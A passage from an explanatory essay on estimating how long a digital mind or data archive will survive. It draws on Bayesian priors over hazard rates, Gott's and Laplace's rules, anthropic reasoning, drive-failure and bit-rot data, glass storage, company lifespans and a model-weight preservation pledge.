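It may not be possible to tell from data how persistent the rates are. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) fits two models to two centuries of US interest rates, one in which rates wander without limit and one in which they return to a long-run average, but the historical record is not enough to distinguish them. No digital archive has a record that long. Decay can be slow even if the rate is not fixed, however. *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational* shows that uncertainty about how a rate will move from one period to the next can also make the discount factor fall as a power of time, far more slowly than an exponential.

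### What Tarsney's model adds

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, applies an unknown constant rate to a donor's choice between spending $1 million on public health and spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction. He estimates that the public health spending would yield 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing extinction risk does good only until an "exogenous nullifying event" erases the difference it made. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation the donor helped save, or another intelligent species could arise or arrive, so that a civilisation would have existed even if humans had gone extinct. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the difference survives to time t with probability e^(−rt).

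Someone who pays to protect a file faces the same two kinds of event. The protection stops making a difference once a later disaster destroys the file, or once someone finds another copy that would have turned up anyway. Because r counts both kinds, it is the rate at which an intervention stops mattering, and it can be higher than the file's own rate of loss.

Tarsney starts counting 1,000 years from now. He is reasonably confident that r is below one in 100 a year, and sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10^−20. His other assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to spending on extinction risk. For example, he assumes that spending $1 million changes the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by only two in a hundred trillion. If humanity settles other stars, spending on extinction risk beats spending on public health when r is below about 0.000135 a year. If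 humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney calls extremely demanding.

The results are very sensitive to r. With space settlement, the long-term option is worth 3.3 times the public health spending when r is one in 10,000, and 33,000 times when r is one in 100,000. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower can make the total ten thousand times larger.

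Averaging over r therefore makes the decision depend mainly on the lowest rates. Tarsney supposes that someone assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to space settlement and, if settlement happens, a probability of one in 1,000 to rates of one in a million or below. He assigns all remaining credence to an Earth-bound future with a rate of one in 1,000. The long-term option is then worth at least 47 times the alternative. Without the credence in very low rates, it is worth about a hundred-thousandth of the alternative. Nearly all of its value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that settlement happens and the rate is very low. Tarsney worries that this reasoning is "fanatical", meaning that it lets tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine the choice.

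This problem affects a survival probability less. Adding one-in-a-million credence in a very low rate of loss can raise S(t) by at most one in a million, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The low rates dominate the result only when someone multiplies S(t) by a quantity that grows with time, or sums it over an endless future. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* describes the same problem in a model of climate damage, where an infinitesimal probability of a discount rate near zero is enough to drive the expected total towards infinity.

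### The low end of the prior is mostly guesswork

For a distant enough date, even a plain survival probability depends on the low end of the prior, which evidence does little to constrain. Ten years of records may help a keeper distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, but they can't distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a trillion.

Suppose a keeper tries to be neutral about the annual rate of loss by spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a billion to one in ten. The archive then has an 84% chance of lasting a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If the keeper extends the range down to one in a trillion, the chance of lasting a century rises only to 89%, but the chance of lasting a billion years rises to 25%, even though nothing about the archive has changed. By lowering the bottom of the range far enough, the keeper can bring the chance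 of surviving to any chosen date as close to 100% as they like.

Tarsney accepts that specifying the whole shape of such a distribution would take a lot of questionable guesswork. Instead he sets minimum credences, the lowest probabilities someone could give to favourable values without being overconfident. But people disagree about those minimums too. Tarsney used one in 100 and one in a million for the probabilities of very fast space travel and of computers powered by whole stars, while an anonymous reviewer suggested they might be as low as 10^−1000. Tarsney thinks the reviewer is overconfident, but concedes that the evidence does not settle the matter.

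### Finding the date at which priors diverge

A keeper can still use this by calculating S(t) under several defensible priors and reporting the date at which the answers diverge. The priors below all have a mean rate of 1% a year and differ only in how they spread credence around it.

| Prior over the rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 37% | 0.005% | below 10^−43 | below 10^−4,000 |
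| Gamma, α = 2 | 44% | 2.8% | 0.04% | 0.000004% |
| Gamma, α = 1 (Sozou) | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Gamma, α = 1/2 | 58% | 22% | 7% | 0.7% |

The keeper first has to choose how much disagreement between the priors to tolerate. If the highest estimate can be at most twice the lowest, the priors reach that limit after about 135 years, when their estimates range from 26% to 52%. The keeper could then report a 37% to 58% chance of lasting a century, and say that beyond about 135 years the estimate depends too much on the choice of prior to give a single figure. Anyone who rejects the top row because nobody knows the rate exactly can extend the 135 years to about 240.

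The result is only as reliable as the set of priors. Four priors with the same mean will give similar estimates early on even if that mean is badly wrong, so the set should include rates that a well-informed critic would defend, and at least one model in which the hazard changes. Giving 10% credence to the 0.01/n² hazard and the rest to Sozou's prior raises the estimated probability of surviving a million years from 0.01% to almost 10%.

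For dates beyond the divergence, a keeper can still set limits on the chance of survival without specifying the whole prior. Suppose the rate of loss is constant and the keeper has at least 1% credence that it is one in a million per year or lower. Their estimated chance of survival to year t must then be at least 1% × e^(−t/1,000,000). If they are also 95% sure that the rate is at least one in 1,000 per year, the chance can be at most 5% + 95% × e^(−t/1,000). Under both assumptions, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is between 1% and 5%, and the chance of lasting a million years is between 0.4% and 5%. At a billion years, the lower limit is practically zero and the upper limit is still 5%. To narrow that range, the keeper would need evidence about rates far below one in a million per year.

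## What having survived so far does and does not show

Every keeper has at least one piece of evidence about the rate of loss, which is that the mind has survived until now. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much such a record is worth under simple assumptions. The chance of surviving each period is constant but unknown, and before seeing any data the keeper considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n periods of survival, the probability of surviving m more is then

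(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

To derive this, let θ be the chance of surviving one period. The prior probability of surviving n periods is the average of θⁿ over all values of θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The prior probability of surviving n + m periods is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the rule.

A mind that has survived 1,000 periods therefore has about a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, a 0.1% chance of surviving another million, and no chance of lasting forever. The hazard in the next period is 1/(n + 2). The rule gives Sozou's curve again, with k equal to 1/(n + 1).

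The choice of period matters only when the record is short. A new archive gets a 50% chance of surviving its first period, whether that period is a day or a year, which is absurd. But once it has lasted ten years, its chance of lasting another century is 9.9% if we count in years and 9.1% if we count in days.

### The prior on zero risk decides the answer

The philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that reasoning like Laplace's can hardly ever confirm a universal law. If someone has examined n things out of N and all of them obey the law, the probability that all N obey it is (n + 1)/(N + 1). This stays close to zero until n is a large share of N, and if N is infinite it is always zero. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist who wrote on probability, concluded that anyone who thinks evidence can support general laws must give those laws some probability in advance.

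"This mind will never be lost" is a universal law about infinitely many periods, so the same remedy is available. Suppose a keeper puts 1% credence on there being no risk and spreads the other 99% evenly over all possible levels of risk, as Laplace did. Survival through 1,000 periods is certain if there is no risk, and has a probability of 1/1,001 under the even spread. Surviving that long therefore multiplies the odds on zero risk by 1,001, which raises both the keeper's credence in zero risk and the estimated chance of lasting forever from 1% to 91%.

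| Prior credence in zero risk | After 1,000 periods | After a million periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

After 1,000 periods, the same record supports answers from 0 to 91%, depending on a number that the keeper chose before looking at it.

The 91% also depends on leaving out very small risks. If the keeper divides the original 1% equally between zero risk and a constant risk of one in a billion per period, each hypothesis ends up with 45.5% credence, because surviving 1,000 periods is almost certain under both. The chance of lasting forever then halves. Jeffreys was thinking of laws of physics, and it is far more reasonable to suppose that a law has no exceptions than that a file on a disk has no risk of being lost.

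### Predicting from present age

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that seems to need no prior. If someone comes across a thing at a moment unrelated to when it began or will end, they are equally likely to be at any point in its lifespan, so there is an even chance that more of its life is ahead than behind. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) gives the probability that the thing will last at least another Y times its present age as 1/(1 + Y). With 95% confidence, its remaining life is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times that age. For a 20-year-old archive, this means between six months and 780 years. For the human species, Gott calculated between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years.

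Gott's best-known successful prediction was about the Berlin Wall. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), an earlier paper by Caves, repeats Gott's account of telling a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

For a long record, Gott's rule gives almost the same numbers as Laplace's, and it too implies zero chance of lasting forever. But Gott assumed only that the observation is made at a random time, without Laplace's assumption of a constant hazard.

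Caves argues that this assumption does not support the prediction. Something observed at a random moment has an even chance of being in the first half of its life only while its age is unknown. If a storage contract always runs for ten years, someone who knows only that it is in force should give even odds that more than half of it remains. If they then learn that it began nine years ago, they should expect one more year, not nine. In general, the chance that something of age t survives to age (1 + Y)t is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t), where S is the survival curve one would have used before learning its age. This equals 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S falls in proportion to 1/t.

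A curve of that kind has no characteristic time scale, so Caves would use Gott's rule only where nobody can identify one. Dogs have an obvious one, their usual lifespan. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered 2:1 odds in Gott's favour, so under the rule Gott could expect to win $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

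In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland (2006) defend a weaker claim, that in many cases greater age makes a longer future more likely. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been shooting for minutes and another that has been shooting for years. The visitor would be surprised if the older one stopped just then, but not if the younger one did. They present Gott's argument as ordinary Bayesian reasoning from a prior that treats no time scale as special, and they hold that someone with better information should use a different prior.

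Caves and the physicist Ken Olum object that age carries no such information. Something long-lived is less likely to be at any particular early age when someone finds it, but it is also more likely to exist when someone looks, and the two effects cancel. The visitor learns only that the geyser's lifespan is at least its present age. Monton and Kierland reply that the visitor's prior may already be about geysers that are shooting now, in which case it needs no correction for long-lived geysers being more likely to be found. They add that the effects do not cancel if the geysers are spread unevenly through time, or if visitors are more likely to arrive at some stages than others.

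Both sides of this disagreement can derive Gott's formula from a prior with no built-in time scale, and both reject the formula for things whose typical lifespans are known. They disagree about whether the prior should describe everything that ever exists or only what exists now.

For a digital mind, the more serious problem is how someone came to observe it. Monton and Kierland discuss a tour bus that takes visitors to a geyser to see it start. The visitors can't infer from the geyser's short record how long geysers last, because they would have seen the same few minutes however long that is. Similarly, all archives of language models are young because the technology is new, so their youth is no evidence that they will soon be lost.

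The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that do not wear out, such as technologies, to have longer expected futures the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) makes this exact by assuming that expected remaining life is always a constant a times present age. The chance of surviving from age t to a later age s is then

(t/s)^(1 + 1/a)

If a is 1, a 1,000-year-old archive will last another 1,000 years on average, but it has only a 25% chance of lasting that long. Gott's rule is the limit as a grows without bound, where the chance of lasting another 1,000 years rises to 50% and the expected remaining life becomes infinite. The hazard at age t is (1 + 1/a)/t, so the chance of lasting forever is zero for every a.

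The effect has to be tested for separately in each kind of thing. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found it in knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between things. In the curve that best fitted the data, the hazard first rises and then falls. The fall covered most of the observed lifespans in every group of facts, so older facts were less likely to be superseded. The paper explains the curve as a mixture of facts with different typical lifespans. The hazard for the group can therefore fall, as it does under Sozou's prior, even if no single fact is getting safer.

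### An agent that never observes its own death

A digital mind could also reason about its own record, which will never include its death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied how this affects AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers a vast class of possible environments that includes every computable one, gives simpler ones more credence, and updates by Bayes' rule. In some of these environments, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that it dies and observes nothing more. (This also means that AIXI implicitly values death at zero reward, which matters for planning.)

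If the true environment is safe whatever the agent does, AIXI's estimate of its probability of death tends to zero (Theorem 9). Each risky environment has a safe twin, which removes the chance of death and scales up the other probabilities to add up to 1. If the true environment is risky, AIXI's credence in it relative to its safe twin can never rise while AIXI survives, and falls each time AIXI survives a real danger (Theorem 10). Only dying could favour the risky environment over its twin, and AIXI can't learn from its own death. Its estimated probability of death on the path it actually follows therefore tends to zero in risky environments as well, whatever the true risk (Theorem 11).

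A simpler agent, which starts out thinking it equally likely that it faces no risk or a 1% risk of dying at each step, shows how strong this effect is. After it survives 1,000 steps, the odds in favour of no risk are about 23,000 to 1. If 100,000 such agents actually face the 1% risk, about four will survive that long. Each will be almost certain that it is safe, although its chance of surviving another 1,000 steps is no better than it was at the start.

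These four have not reasoned badly. As their odds imply, if half of all such agents were in safe environments, only about one in 23,000 of those that survived 1,000 steps would be at risk. These four are wrong because they are among those few. An agent facing any constant risk also has no chance of surviving to the limit that Theorem 11 describes.

Martin and colleagues distinguish between an agent learning that it will live forever and learning that it is immortal, meaning that it would survive whatever it did. In their example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns what would happen if it did. It becomes sure that it will survive while still believing that a jump might kill it. Similarly, a keeper who has always replaced failed copies promptly has evidence that the archive survives with repairs, but none that it would survive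 without them.

### Is one's own survival ordinary evidence?

Some researchers think that survival needs special treatment when the person reasoning could not have existed otherwise. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on the historical record systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing. They start with a catastrophe that has a prior probability P and that humans would survive with probability Q. Given that humans exist now, *Anthropic Shadow* gives the probability that it happened as

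PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors would find traces of a catastrophe in about one period out of eleven, although the true rate is one in two. As Q approaches zero, they would find almost no traces, however high P was.

The formula is correct, but it takes P as given, and in practice P is unknown and we have to estimate it. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival is ordinary evidence that P is low, and that this evidence cancels the bias.

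Suppose a civilisation has lasted eleven periods and finds traces of one catastrophe, and each catastrophe has a 90% chance of ending it. The chance of a catastrophe in each period could be one in two or one in eleven. Among civilisations that survive, a record of one catastrophe is about four times more likely at the higher rate. But surviving all eleven periods is 281 times more likely at the lower rate. Together, the record and the survival favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1. Eleven tosses of a biased coin with one head would favour the lower rate by the same ratio, because the 10% chance of surviving the one catastrophe is the same under both rates and cancels out.

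Thomas argues that someone whose existence depended on the absence of fatal eruptions should reach the same estimate as a Martian who has the same information about Earth but was never in danger. If he is right, a digital mind and a keeper with the same information should agree about the mind's risks, even though only the keeper could have observed its loss. It seems right that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and not on whether they could easily have had different evidence. This principle also explains why the few surviving agents in the earlier example were unlucky and not irrational.

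The doomsday argument draws a pessimistic conclusion from a different fact, that someone is among the early members of their civilisation. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) describe it using two possible sizes for a civilisation, the larger containing R times as many people as the smaller. If someone can treat themselves as a randomly chosen member, they are certain to be among the early people if the civilisation stays small, but have only a 1/R chance of this if it grows large. If both sizes are equally likely beforehand and R is a million, finding oneself early cuts the chance of a large civilisation to about one in a million.

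Gerig and colleagues reply that the universe may contain many civilisations. If a large civilisation contains R times as many people as a small one, a random person is R times more likely to be in it. This cancels the lower chance of being early in a large civilisation. A weaker form of the argument remains, since being early is still evidence that most civilisations stay small. If every value for the fraction that grow large is equally likely in advance, and R is a million, the chance that our civilisation grows large is about 7%.

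Other priors give very different answers. Two of the paper's models treat the number of threats as unknown and assume that half of all civilisations survive each one. The paper's formulas give both models about a 40% initial chance of a large future, although the printed figures are near 80%. After updating, the chance is about 2% if the prior probability falls very quickly as the number of threats rises, and about four in a million if it falls more slowly.

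One can also reject the way the doomsday argument samples people. Under the self-indication assumption, a person reasons as if randomly chosen from all the people who might have existed, which favours theories under which more people exist. This cancels the doomsday argument completely, and Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to accept it. A digital mind could run a similar argument on the moments of its own life. An endless life has infinitely many moments, so finding itself young would count overwhelmingly against living forever, unless the mind also counted an endless life as more likely to include the present moment. Keepers don't have this problem, because they are not a random sample of the mind's moments.

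A more optimistic claim comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If some branch always contains a surviving version of an observer, that observer may never experience an end. *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018) defends a general form of this claim, which requires a universe large enough to contain endless copies with different histories and a theory of identity on which any such copy is a continuation of the original. Critics object that a duplicate elsewhere is not the person who died, and that the surviving branches make up an ever smaller share of reality. Turchin replies that the shrinking share matters only under some views of identity and some preferences, but he accepts that the claim is uncertain and warns that survival might mean endless injury and suffering. Even if the claim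 is true, it doesn't change S(t) for a keeper, because a record with a 99% chance of being lost is gone in branches that together have 99% of the weight.

### Using records that include what was lost

The best practical remedy is to look at many comparable things, including those that no longer exist. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is not evidence about the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack would not be in the sample. If the researcher had chosen ten people on the diet when they were young and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence in its favor. Similarly, a survey of archives that exist today will find that none has been lost.

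Suppose that 200 archives opened 50 years ago and that 170 still exist. Someone who studies only the survivors sees 8,500 archive-years without a loss and, using Laplace's rule, would estimate the annual risk at about one in 8,500. If the other 30 lasted 25 years on average, the full record contains 30 losses in 9,250 archive-years, an annual risk of about one in 310, which is about 27 times the estimate from survivors alone.

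A full record can also show whether older archives are safer, which a single survivor's age cannot. Among very old people, the older ones are not safer. *Is there a cap on longevity* (2021) reviews data on people who lived past 110 and estimates that they have about a 50% chance of surviving each further year (95% confidence interval 46% to 53%), whatever their current age. A 110-year-old therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of living another 20 years, whereas Gott's rule would give 85%.

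The keeper still has to decide which archives are comparable. A university's tape library and a commercial data centre may fail for different reasons, so the hazard rate in their combined record may fall only because the less durable archives fail first. The record should also include near misses and failed repairs, which are more common than total losses and show which protections worked.

Even a complete record will contain no disaster that destroyed every archive at once. If Thomas is right, this absence is ordinary evidence that such disasters are rare, but it is weak. Electronic storage has existed for about 80 years without one, which favours an annual risk of one in a million over one of 1% by only about 2.2 to 1. To estimate common-cause risks more precisely, a keeper has to study what could cause them.

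## Hardware, keepers and decisions to delete

Over the next few centuries, the main threats to a digital mind are drive failures, company closures and people's decisions to delete files. These happen often enough for researchers to count many of them, so an estimate for the next 50 years can draw on much more data than one for the next million years.

For someone to be able to run the mind at some future date, five things must hold on that date:

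- The data are intact.
- A machine and software that can run them exist.
- Someone pays for the power and upkeep.
- A keeper is willing to continue.
- The law allows it.

Suppose each of the five requirements has a 90% chance of holding 50 years from now. The chance that all five hold is 59% if they are independent, and 50% if no two failures ever coincide. If failures tend to coincide, the chance is higher, up to 90%. A bankrupt keeper, for example, stops paying for power and stops repairing disks at the same time. For a set of copies, shared causes of failure instead lower the chance of survival, because only one copy has to survive and a shared cause can destroy them all.

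### How often drives fail

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure figures for its hard drives for more than 13 years. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 drives between April and June 2026, an annualized rate of 1.73%, the highest in some time. Backblaze gives rates of 1.36% for all of 2025 and 1.30% over the lifetime of the fleet.

Failure rates vary widely around these averages. Two closely related 12 TB models, both about seven years old, had annual failure rates of 1.08% and 7.63% in the latest quarter. One 8 TB model had no failures, but Backblaze had only 239 of those drives, and at the average rate a group that small has a 36% chance of getting through a quarter without a failure. Drives of the oldest model have been running for 9.6 years on average, so we can't use the data to predict how a 50-year-old drive would behave.

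Keepers avoid that question by replacing drives. A drive with a 1.36% annual failure rate has about a one in 27,000 chance of failing on any given day. If a keeper stores two copies on independent drives and replaces a failed drive within a day, the chance of losing both is about one in two million a year. A third copy lowers it to about one in 50 billion.

But drives in the same place do not fail independently. In late 2025, a group of 1,073 ageing drives in one part of a data centre reached an annual failure rate of 10.29%. Backblaze's staff suspected vibration after ruling out temperature. Another model had reached 16.95% in the previous quarter, which Backblaze linked to firmware work with the manufacturer, Toshiba. Two copies stored in either group would have been much more likely to fail together than the calculation above assumes.

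### Why nobody can test an archive for a century

Data can also change without any drive failing. Rosenthal (2008), in *Bit Preservation*, asked how reliable storage would have to be to give a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a 50% chance of lasting a century without a single error. He assumed that every bit has the same small, independent chance of flipping in each period, like a radioactive atom decaying. If a bit's half-life is H, then n bits all last T years with probability

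2^(−nT/H)

This equals one half when H = nT. A petabyte has 8 × 10^15 bits, so H must be 8 × 10^17 years, or about 60 million times the age of the universe.

A digital mind might be much smaller than a petabyte. A language model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. Keeping it free of errors for a century with the same probability requires a bit half-life of 1.6 × 10^15 years. That is 1/500 of the half-life required for a petabyte, but still more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

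Measured performance was far worse than this. In 2007 the particle physics laboratory CERN reported writing about 97 petabytes to its storage systems and checking them over six months. About 1.2 bytes in every billion were permanently wrong, which Rosenthal converts to a bit half-life of at most 200 million years. At that rate, a 2 TB model would have about 2,400 bad bytes after six months. Whether this counts as loss depends on how much error the keeper's definition of survival allows. Errors scattered through the model might leave its behaviour almost unchanged, but they could do much more damage in a compressed file.

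Backups and repairs can greatly improve on the CERN figure, but no affordable test could confirm that the improvement was enough. Rosenthal imagines filling a thousand one-petabyte systems with data and checking them a year later. If they were just good enough, he would expect about five flipped bits, although his figure for the half-life of a bit implies nearly seven. Either number is too small to estimate the error rate with much confidence, and the test would cost ten times as much as keeping one petabyte for a century.

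Manufacturers therefore rely on models. *Keeping Bits Safe* (Rosenthal, 2010) describes a Sun Microsystems product with a claimed average time to data loss of 2.4 million years. Ten machines could have this average even if three lost data in the first year, as long as the others lasted long enough. Sun also disclaimed all liability for lost data. Another model, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, assumed that failures were independent and software had no bugs, and it left out operator error, insider sabotage and outside attacks. Rosenthal concludes that such models give only the minimum rate of loss.

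Studies of real systems consistently find correlated failures, and the repair process can expose damage that nobody had noticed. Over 41 months, more than 1.5 million drives in NetApp systems had over 400,000 cases of silent corruption. More than 30,000 of these were found only while a system was rebuilding its data after a failure, when it matters most that the remaining data is intact.

Rosenthal calls bit preservation unsolvable in the sense that no experiment could confirm in time that a system is reliable enough. An archive may still survive, but a keeper who claims a very low risk of loss is relying mostly on assumptions.

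He advises keeping several copies on different kinds of system, checking them often and using a good copy to repair any damage. Identical systems are cheaper to run, but a single bug can damage the same data in all of them. If another company stores the copies and the keeper asks only for a file's checksum, a short number calculated from its contents, the company could return one that it saved earlier even if it has since lost the file. To prevent this, the keeper can send a random number and ask for a checksum of that number combined with the file, because the company needs the file to calculate it.

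### Glass that needs no repairs

Magnetic tapes and hard disks degrade within years or decades, according to Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026), so an archive that uses them lasts only if someone keeps copying the data. A more durable medium could survive a period with no keeper.

Glass is the best recent candidate. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* (Microsoft Research Project Silica team, 2026) describes using a laser to make tiny marks in 301 layers inside a glass plate 12 cm square and 2 mm thick. One plate holds 4.8 TB, enough for two copies of the trillion-weight model. The team also wrote data in borosilicate glass, a cheaper material common in ovenware, and their ageing tests suggest that these data would last more than 10,000 years.

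The team estimated the lifetime by extrapolating from tests that used heat to speed up ageing. The estimate is 10,000 years at 290 °C and longer at room temperature, but it excludes mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, according to Nature Asia. It also can't include the chance that someone loses the plate or throws it away. If that chance is 1% a year, the plate has a half-life of 69 years, however durable the marks are.

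Rosenthal was sceptical of earlier media whose makers made similar claims, such as a "stone" DVD said to last 1,000 years. A petabyte would have filled 200,000 of these discs, and many could be damaged or lost in a century. This objection is weaker for a single digital mind, which might fit on one glass plate. A keeper could make a hundred copies and store each in a different place.

Someone would still have to be able to read them. Melissa Terras, a professor of digital cultural heritage at the University of Edinburgh, questions whether the necessary instructions and technology will still exist, according to LiFO's *Από το cloud στο γυαλί*. The clay tablets of the royal library at Nineveh are a precedent. They lay in the ruins without a keeper for almost 2,500 years, and when archaeologists dug them up in the nineteenth century, scholars were still working out how to read the script.

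Glass is also not yet a product that a keeper can rely on. Microsoft completed the research project in 2025, and its slides, *Project Silica* (2026), describe the laser as the only obstacle to commercial use. At the reported 25.6 million bits a second, one laser beam would take about 17 days to fill a 4.8 TB plate. That is acceptable for preserving a retired model's weights but would be awkward for a mind that keeps forming new memories.

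### Why error correction is cheap

A running mind must also compute correctly. The simplest protection is to perform each step on several machines and use the most common answer. If each machine independently makes an error once in a million steps, three machines give a wrong majority only when at least two of them make an error on the same step. The chance of that is about 3 × (10^−6)², or three in a trillion.

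| Machines | Chance of a wrong majority per step | Steps before the total risk reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 10,000 |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 3 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 10^15 |
| 7 | 4 in 10^23 | 3 × 10^20 |

Each additional pair of machines lets the mind run for roughly 300,000 times as many steps, so the hardware needed for w steps grows only in proportion to log(w). *AGI and Lock-in* explains that the total number of operations, including the repeated ones, grows in proportion to w log(w). The table assumes that the voting itself is reliable, but designs that also protect the voting need hardware that grows at the same logarithmic rate.

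A keeper can protect stored data even more efficiently. Under some assumptions about errors, the noisy-channel theorem from information theory shows that adding a fixed proportion of extra data can make the chance of error in a long enough message as small as the keeper likes.

These methods work on digital data, where a slightly distorted 1 still counts as a 1, so small errors do not build up. They also require errors to be sufficiently independent. That assumption is reasonable for stray particles that each flip one bit, but not for a meteor that destroys the whole computer. The keeper needs copies in other places to protect the data against such an event.

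### Five copies and one shared fault

Suppose a keeper has copies at five sites, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day. This is pessimistic, since each site would lose its copy about once every three years. The keeper notices each loss and replaces the copy within a day.

If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five copies on the same day is 0.001^5, or one in 10^15. A billion years has about 3.65 × 10^11 days, so the chance of survival is

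e^(−10^−15 × 3.65 × 10^11) = e^(−0.000365) = 99.96%

The result depends heavily on prompt repair. If the keeper checks the copies only once a month, each has about a 3% chance of being lost between checks. The collection's half-life then falls from about two trillion years to 2.5 million years, and its chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero.

It depends even more on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose a small share of the losses at each site come from something that destroys all five copies at once, such as a faulty update or a mistaken delete command.

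| Share of losses that hit all five copies | 100 years | 1,000 years | A billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.96% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 69% |
| 1 in a million | over 99.99% | 99.96% | below 10^−158 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 69% | below 10^−158,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 69% | 3% | below 10^−1,500,000 |

If one loss in 1,000 destroys every copy, the archive's half-life is about 1,900 years, and adding a sixth site barely extends it. To give the archive a 99% chance of lasting a billion years, the keeper would need to know that such a fault occurs less than once in 100 billion years, and thirteen years of drive records are far too few to show that.

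The table is more encouraging over a century, though. A careful keeper with five sites could probably limit the technical risk to a few percent, but it is less certain that the keeper will still exist by then.

### How long keepers last

In *The Mortality of Companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They found a typical half-life of about ten years, whatever the sector. A company's risk of disappearing was roughly the same at every age, so these companies show no Lindy effect.

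Daepp and colleagues count mergers and acquisitions as deaths, so a company can disappear from these data without its files being lost. A buyer usually acquires the files too, and can then decide whether to keep them. The ten-year half-life therefore measures how long a company lasts as a separate business, and its archive may last longer.

States last longer. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Arbesman found that the lifespans of ancient empires fit a constant risk of collapse, with an average of about 220 years. At that rate, a state has about a 63% chance of lasting another century. In *The Vulnerability of Aging States* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues instead found that the risk of collapse among hundreds of premodern states rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off, so a young state's record could make its future look safer than it is. These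 were agrarian societies, and it is hard to know how well either result applies to modern governments. A government can also close an archive or destroy its records without collapsing.

Research archives may be closer to what a digital mind needs. *Disappearing Repositories* (Strecker, Pampel and colleagues, 2023) identified 191 repositories of research data that had closed, about 6% of those in a large registry. Their median age at closure was 12 years. Most repositories in the registry were still open, so this figure is not a half-life. The more useful finding is that 44% of the closed repositories had moved data to another repository.

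Indefinite storage can be affordable if costs keep falling. If the annual cost falls by a constant share f each year, the total cost for all time is the first year's cost divided by f. Rosenthal cites a British Library estimate that storage costs were falling by 30% a year, which would make the total 3.3 times the first year's cost, but he warns that this decline might not continue. If costs fell by only 5% a year, the total would be 20 times the first year's cost, or $2,000 for a file that costs $100 to store in the first year. Running the mind could cost far more than storing it, so a shortage of money is more likely to leave the mind paused than to destroy its record.

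### Turning a promise into a probability

In 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its released models, and of models it uses significantly for internal work from then on, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, adds an exception for "extreme cases (e.g. legal requirement)" and says Anthropic will try to preserve the weights beyond the company's lifetime.

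These commitments require Anthropic to keep the weights, but not to run them again. They also don't cover the memories of particular conversations or the software and hardware needed to run the model. Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it and records its answers, including some of what it says about itself, but this record can't replace the missing memories.

The chance that such a promise protects the weights depends partly on how long the company lasts. If Anthropic has the same ten-year half-life as the companies in Daepp and colleagues' study, its chance of lasting 50 years is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. A promise that ends with the company therefore has about a 3% chance of protecting the weights for that long, even if the company never breaks it.

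Now suppose that whenever a keeper fails, there is a probability q that it hands the archive to another keeper with the same half-life. Only the remaining share of failures, 1 − q, destroys the archive, so the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = (1/2)^((1 − q)t/10)

| Chance of a successful handover | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 44% | 14% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
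| 95% | 84% | 71% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

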